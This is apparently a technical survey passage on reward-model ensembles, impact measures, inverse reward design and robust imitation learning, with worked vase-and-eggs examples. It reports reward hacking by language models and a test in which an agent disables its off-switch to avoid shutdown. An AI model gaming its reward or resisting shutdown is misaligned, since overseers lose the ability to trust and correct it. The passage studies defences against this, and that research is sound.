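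Ensembles are less useful when their members make the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models shared some error patterns. Ensembles did better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, than when they differed only in the later fine-tuning.

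The digit networks resemble the more diverse kind, since each starts from its own random weights. But they share an architecture and a dataset, and they already all treat an O as a zero. A language model also has far more ways to find an error that its reward models share than an agent with eleven actions does. Eisenstein et al. showed in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* that even best-of-n selection favours responses on which reward models are more likely to disagree. Pessimism can penalise those responses, but not the ones that every model overrates.

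Later research has reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output layers did about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several other variants, including averaging the parameters of models trained under different conditions. However, reward models that share most of a network could be more likely to make the same errors.

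Another approach measures unfamiliarity directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the internal features of a single reward model on typical responses. The network's predictions should be worse for unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. This can penalise a response even if every member of an ensemble would have given it a high reward.

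The test was to choose among up to 512 answers to each problem. On grade-school mathematics, the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best but fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 was 81.1%. The penalty gave weaker protection on a set of varied reasoning tasks unlike those used to train the predictor, where accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, compared with a fall to 1.7% for the reward model alone. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%, so the reward model did more harm than good on these tasks.

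A penalty for unfamiliarity would not necessarily make the agent more cautious when it sees the boot. The agent chooses among eleven actions for the same unfamiliar image, so a penalty that depended only on the image would lower every action's predicted reward by the same amount and leave the agent's choice unchanged.

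## Avoiding side effects: reward ensembles and impact measures compared

A side effect is a harmful change to the world that the stated reward does not cover. Many researchers try to prevent side effects with impact measures, which penalise an agent for how much it changes the world or its own options. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also want agents to avoid harms that no designer listed in advance. However, in the main text, neither version of their paper cites the principal impact-measure papers or inverse reward design, an earlier method that resembles theirs. A comparison therefore has to draw on the wider literature.

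Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss both ideas in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of research problems. Their example is a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. A penalty for breaking the vase would protect only the vase, so they suggest broader remedies, including a general penalty for changing the environment and an agent that is uncertain about its reward.

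Amodei and colleagues base the second suggestion on a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good, because the world is already arranged fairly well for people. The networks in a reward ensemble have no such prior, so if their training rewards never penalised breaking a vase, they may all predict that breaking one is harmless.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide an impact penalty into two parts. One is a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The other is a measure d of how far the actual state s deviates from it. On each step the agent receives

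reward − λ · d(s; s′)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their measure uses the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already at y, 0 if it can never get there, and in between it falls with the number of steps needed. (In the undiscounted version, distance doesn't matter and R is simply the highest achievable chance of ever getting there.) Relative reachability is then the average loss across all states y:

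d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. Suppose that half of all states contain an intact vase. Breaking it puts that half permanently out of reach, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5λ.

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues object that any irreversible action gets the maximum penalty under this measure, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. They tested both measures in a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The short route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so the simpler measure penalised both equally and the agent took the short one. With relative reachability, it took the longer route and scored close to the optimum.

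For each penalty and environment, the researchers tried eight values of λ and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. This shows that a good value exists, but a designer would have to find it without that score.

Under relative reachability, each further piece of damage can also add less to the penalty than the last. If a room holds many vases and every combination of whole and broken ones is a possible state, each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5λ to the penalty, the second 0.25λ and the tenth about 0.001λ. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which might correct this.

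### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's options by what it could earn. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which the agent does not try to collect. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could get by taking action a in state s and then doing its best on auxiliary reward i. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

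Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward falls by λ times this penalty, divided by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

Turner and colleagues' method relies on the idea that drastic actions affect many goals at once. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine can no longer make any product that requires that machine, and these products may well include whatever the designers wanted. The auxiliary set therefore doesn't need to include the correct reward. Turner and colleagues normally drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random, but found that five were enough.

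They tested the method in five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner;
- bumping into a person;
- disabling an off-switch;
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back;
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

An agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment got the best possible outcome in all five tests. An ordinary reinforcement learner did so in two. An older form of relative reachability did so in three, and Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their baseline and absolute-value penalty. The results are clear, but the tests are small, and the researchers built or chose each one to expose a particular fault.

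### Options and guesses

Attainable utility preservation and reward ensembles both use many reward functions, but for different purposes. Attainable utility preservation uses auxiliary rewards to measure what the agent could still do, so they can be random, even if none of them reflects what people want. The members of a reward ensemble are guesses at the real reward, so at least some of them must give a harmful outcome low reward for the agent to avoid it.

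Impact measures do not help with the boot in the digit task, because the next image does not depend on the agent's action. The agent can reach the same states whether it names a digit or asks for help. It is also equally able to earn any auxiliary reward that depends only on the state, like those in Turner and colleagues' tests. Every action therefore gets a penalty of zero, and the agent guesses as before.

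### Inverse reward design

The ensemble has closer relatives among methods that infer what a designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about the true reward. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

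Here V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β is the designer's skill. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate true reward. If the training environment contains no lava, a reward that penalises lava leads to the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. A written reward that omits lava is therefore no evidence against a lava penalty in the true reward.

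In the experiment, a simulated robot trained on a map of dirt and grass, then had to reach a target on a map that was 5% lava. In the harder version, it had no terrain labels, only 50 numbers per square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The robot sampled possible true rewards and planned for the worst of them. It entered lava on fewer runs than a robot that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward was based on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

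In both reward ensembles and inverse reward design, uncertainty comes from what training doesn't determine about the reward. Inverse reward design calculates this uncertainty from an explicit prior and a model of the designer, and its experiments assume that reward is a weighted sum of features. An ensemble doesn't need a handwritten prior or linear rewards, but its uncertainty estimate is rougher.

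Krakovna and colleagues point out that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is right for the training environment, a limit that applies equally to the ensemble. If the training room was full of vases and the designer forgot to penalise breaking them, the agent has no reason to doubt that breaking them is fine, but an impact measure could still protect the vases.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise two more difficulties. A robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect that it will need to ask the designer questions. (Asking for help in the digit task is a crude version of this, since the agent learns nothing from the answer.)

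The other difficulty is that worst-case planning needs a reference point. Adding a constant to all of a model's rewards doesn't change which action is best under that model, but it can change whether the model counts as the worst. The k-of-N search may have a mild form of this problem. A network that predicts low rewards on a new road whatever the car does can take the place, among the k worst, of one that predicts low rewards only for driving fast.

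### Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, start from a probability distribution over rewards and find the policy that maximises

w · (average value) + (1 − w) · CVaR

The designer sets w between 0, which counts only the worst cases, and 1, which counts only the average. The reward distribution can come from earlier tasks, human demonstrations or inverse reward design. The method, called BROIL, finds the best policy for the sampled rewards directly by solving a linear program, instead of approaching it over many rounds. Mohammedalamen and colleagues cite a later version of BROIL in their 2025 article.

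In one experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts. Replacement was expensive, while doing nothing cost little on average but was increasingly likely to be very expensive as the machine aged. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions and set CVaR to cover the worst 1%. The policy never replaced parts with w = 1, but with w = 0 it sometimes replaced them in the second and third of four stages of ageing and always in the last. Intermediate values of w greatly improved the worst cases while slightly reducing average value.

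The researchers wrote the distribution of costs themselves, so the agent did not have to discover that neglect could be disastrous. Mohammedalamen and colleagues object to tailoring an agent's beliefs to a task in this way. Learning from demonstrations avoids the problem, but demonstrations may reveal little about how bad a disaster would be. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) used a grid with a cliff along one side. From 10,000 simulated runs by an agent that took no special care, a standard method inferred that the cliff was bad but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. When a human player could give up some reward to move more carefully, ten runs were enough to show that falling was catastrophic, although the estimates varied considerably.

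BROIL can also use the demonstrator as a reference point when scoring a policy. In another experiment, a demonstrator walked only on white squares, so the penalty for red ones was unclear. Under absolute scoring, the most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might also carry a high penalty. When policies were scored relative to the demonstrator, the most cautious one avoided red squares entirely.

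### A vase and some eggs

Suppose an agent's task is worth 1.0 if the agent goes straight through a vase and 0.8 if it goes around. Twenty reward models all rate the detour at 0.8. Sixteen rate the vase route at 1.0, and four rate it at 0.2, perhaps because a penalty they learned for other collisions carries over to vases. The vase route's average rating is 0.84, which favours breaking the vase, but the average of its five lowest ratings is 0.36, which favours going around.

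If only one rating were low, the five lowest would average 0.84 and the agent would break the vase. If none were low, it would break the vase for any k.

If a single reward with an impact penalty of 0.5λ for breaking the vase replaces the ensemble, the vase route is worth 1.0 − 0.5λ, so the agent goes around once λ exceeds 0.4. But the same penalty applies to a cook who has to break eggs for a dish worth 1.0, and once λ exceeds 2, the cook does better by making nothing. With an ensemble that has learned from examples where breaking eggs was rewarded, the cook still makes the dish.

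| Method | Vase | Eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst five of 20 models, four low ratings for the vase route | Goes around | Breaks them |
| Worst five of 20 models, no low ratings | Breaks it | Breaks them |
| Impact penalty, λ = 0.2 | Breaks it | Breaks them |
| Impact penalty, λ = 1 | Goes around | Breaks them |
| Impact penalty, λ = 3 | Goes around | Makes nothing |

Krakovna and colleagues use a similar pair of examples and answer that the reward for an omelette should outweigh the penalty. Here that works for any λ between 0.4 and 2, but this range depends on the dish being valuable. A penalty strong enough to save the vase must exceed 0.2, the reward lost by taking the detour, so it also blocks every equally large change that earns less than 0.2.

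Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. That would work for the dish worth 1.0, because the cook starts work when λ drops just below 2, and the vase is still safe at that value. For a dish worth 0.1, the cook would start only once λ fell below 0.2, and by then the agent would already be breaking the vase.

### Which baseline?

The choice of baseline has caused the most trouble for impact measures. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Agents that used this baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible.

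Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but creates an incentive for the agent to undo its own work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. With this baseline, many versions of the penalty led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

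The usual remedy is the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. To catch delayed harm, such as the harm from putting a vase on a conveyor belt, the agent also simulates what would happen if it did nothing afterwards. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility did well in the sushi, vase and box tests. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the baseline and penalises only harmful effects.

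But doing nothing is not always harmless. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that stops moving while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that will crash if the agent does nothing. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but concede that it is hard to define one for every task. A designer who chooses a default for each task again supplies safety information in advance.

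Another possible default is to ask a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to use as a reference value the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. This would suit the digit task, where help is always available, better than it would suit a car halfway round a bend, which can't wait for help.

### Blocking useful change

Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses, even when the agent is becoming better at something useful. Turner and colleagues reasonably defend this by pointing out that an agent due for shutdown can gain a great deal of ability by disabling its off-switch. In their tests, a version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while the full version allowed the shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the baseline in which the agent never acts,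 but they also warn that penalising gains can still get in the way of desirable change.

Computation is a further obstacle. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is feasible only in small environments. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a representative sample of states, and Turner and colleagues argue that learning a few auxiliary values should scale better. The agent also needs to predict the effects of its actions, much as the k-of-N search needs known transitions. Predicting effects is already hard for language models that act through software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites Li's finding that leading agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

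### Combining the two

The two methods fit together fairly easily. One could subtract the same impact penalty from every reward model and then search for a k-of-N robust policy. For any given policy, the penalty lowers its value under every model by the same amount, so the k worst models stay the same. The combined score is

(k-of-N value of the policy) − λ · (average penalty)

With a stepwise baseline, the penalty depends only on the current state and action, so it can be part of the reward. The convergence proof for k-of-N should then still apply, with a larger bound on rewards.

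Combining the two methods could allow a weaker penalty. When only one of the 20 models gives the vase route a low rating, the five lowest ratings average 0.84, so λ has to exceed only 0.08 to protect the vase, compared with 0.4 for the penalty alone. With λ just above 0.08, the cook can still break eggs for any dish worth more than about 0.04. If no model gives the route a low rating, λ still has to exceed 0.4.

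Someone still has to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ automatically, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones. This adjustment requires feedback on each action, which an agent seeing a boot for the first time does not get.
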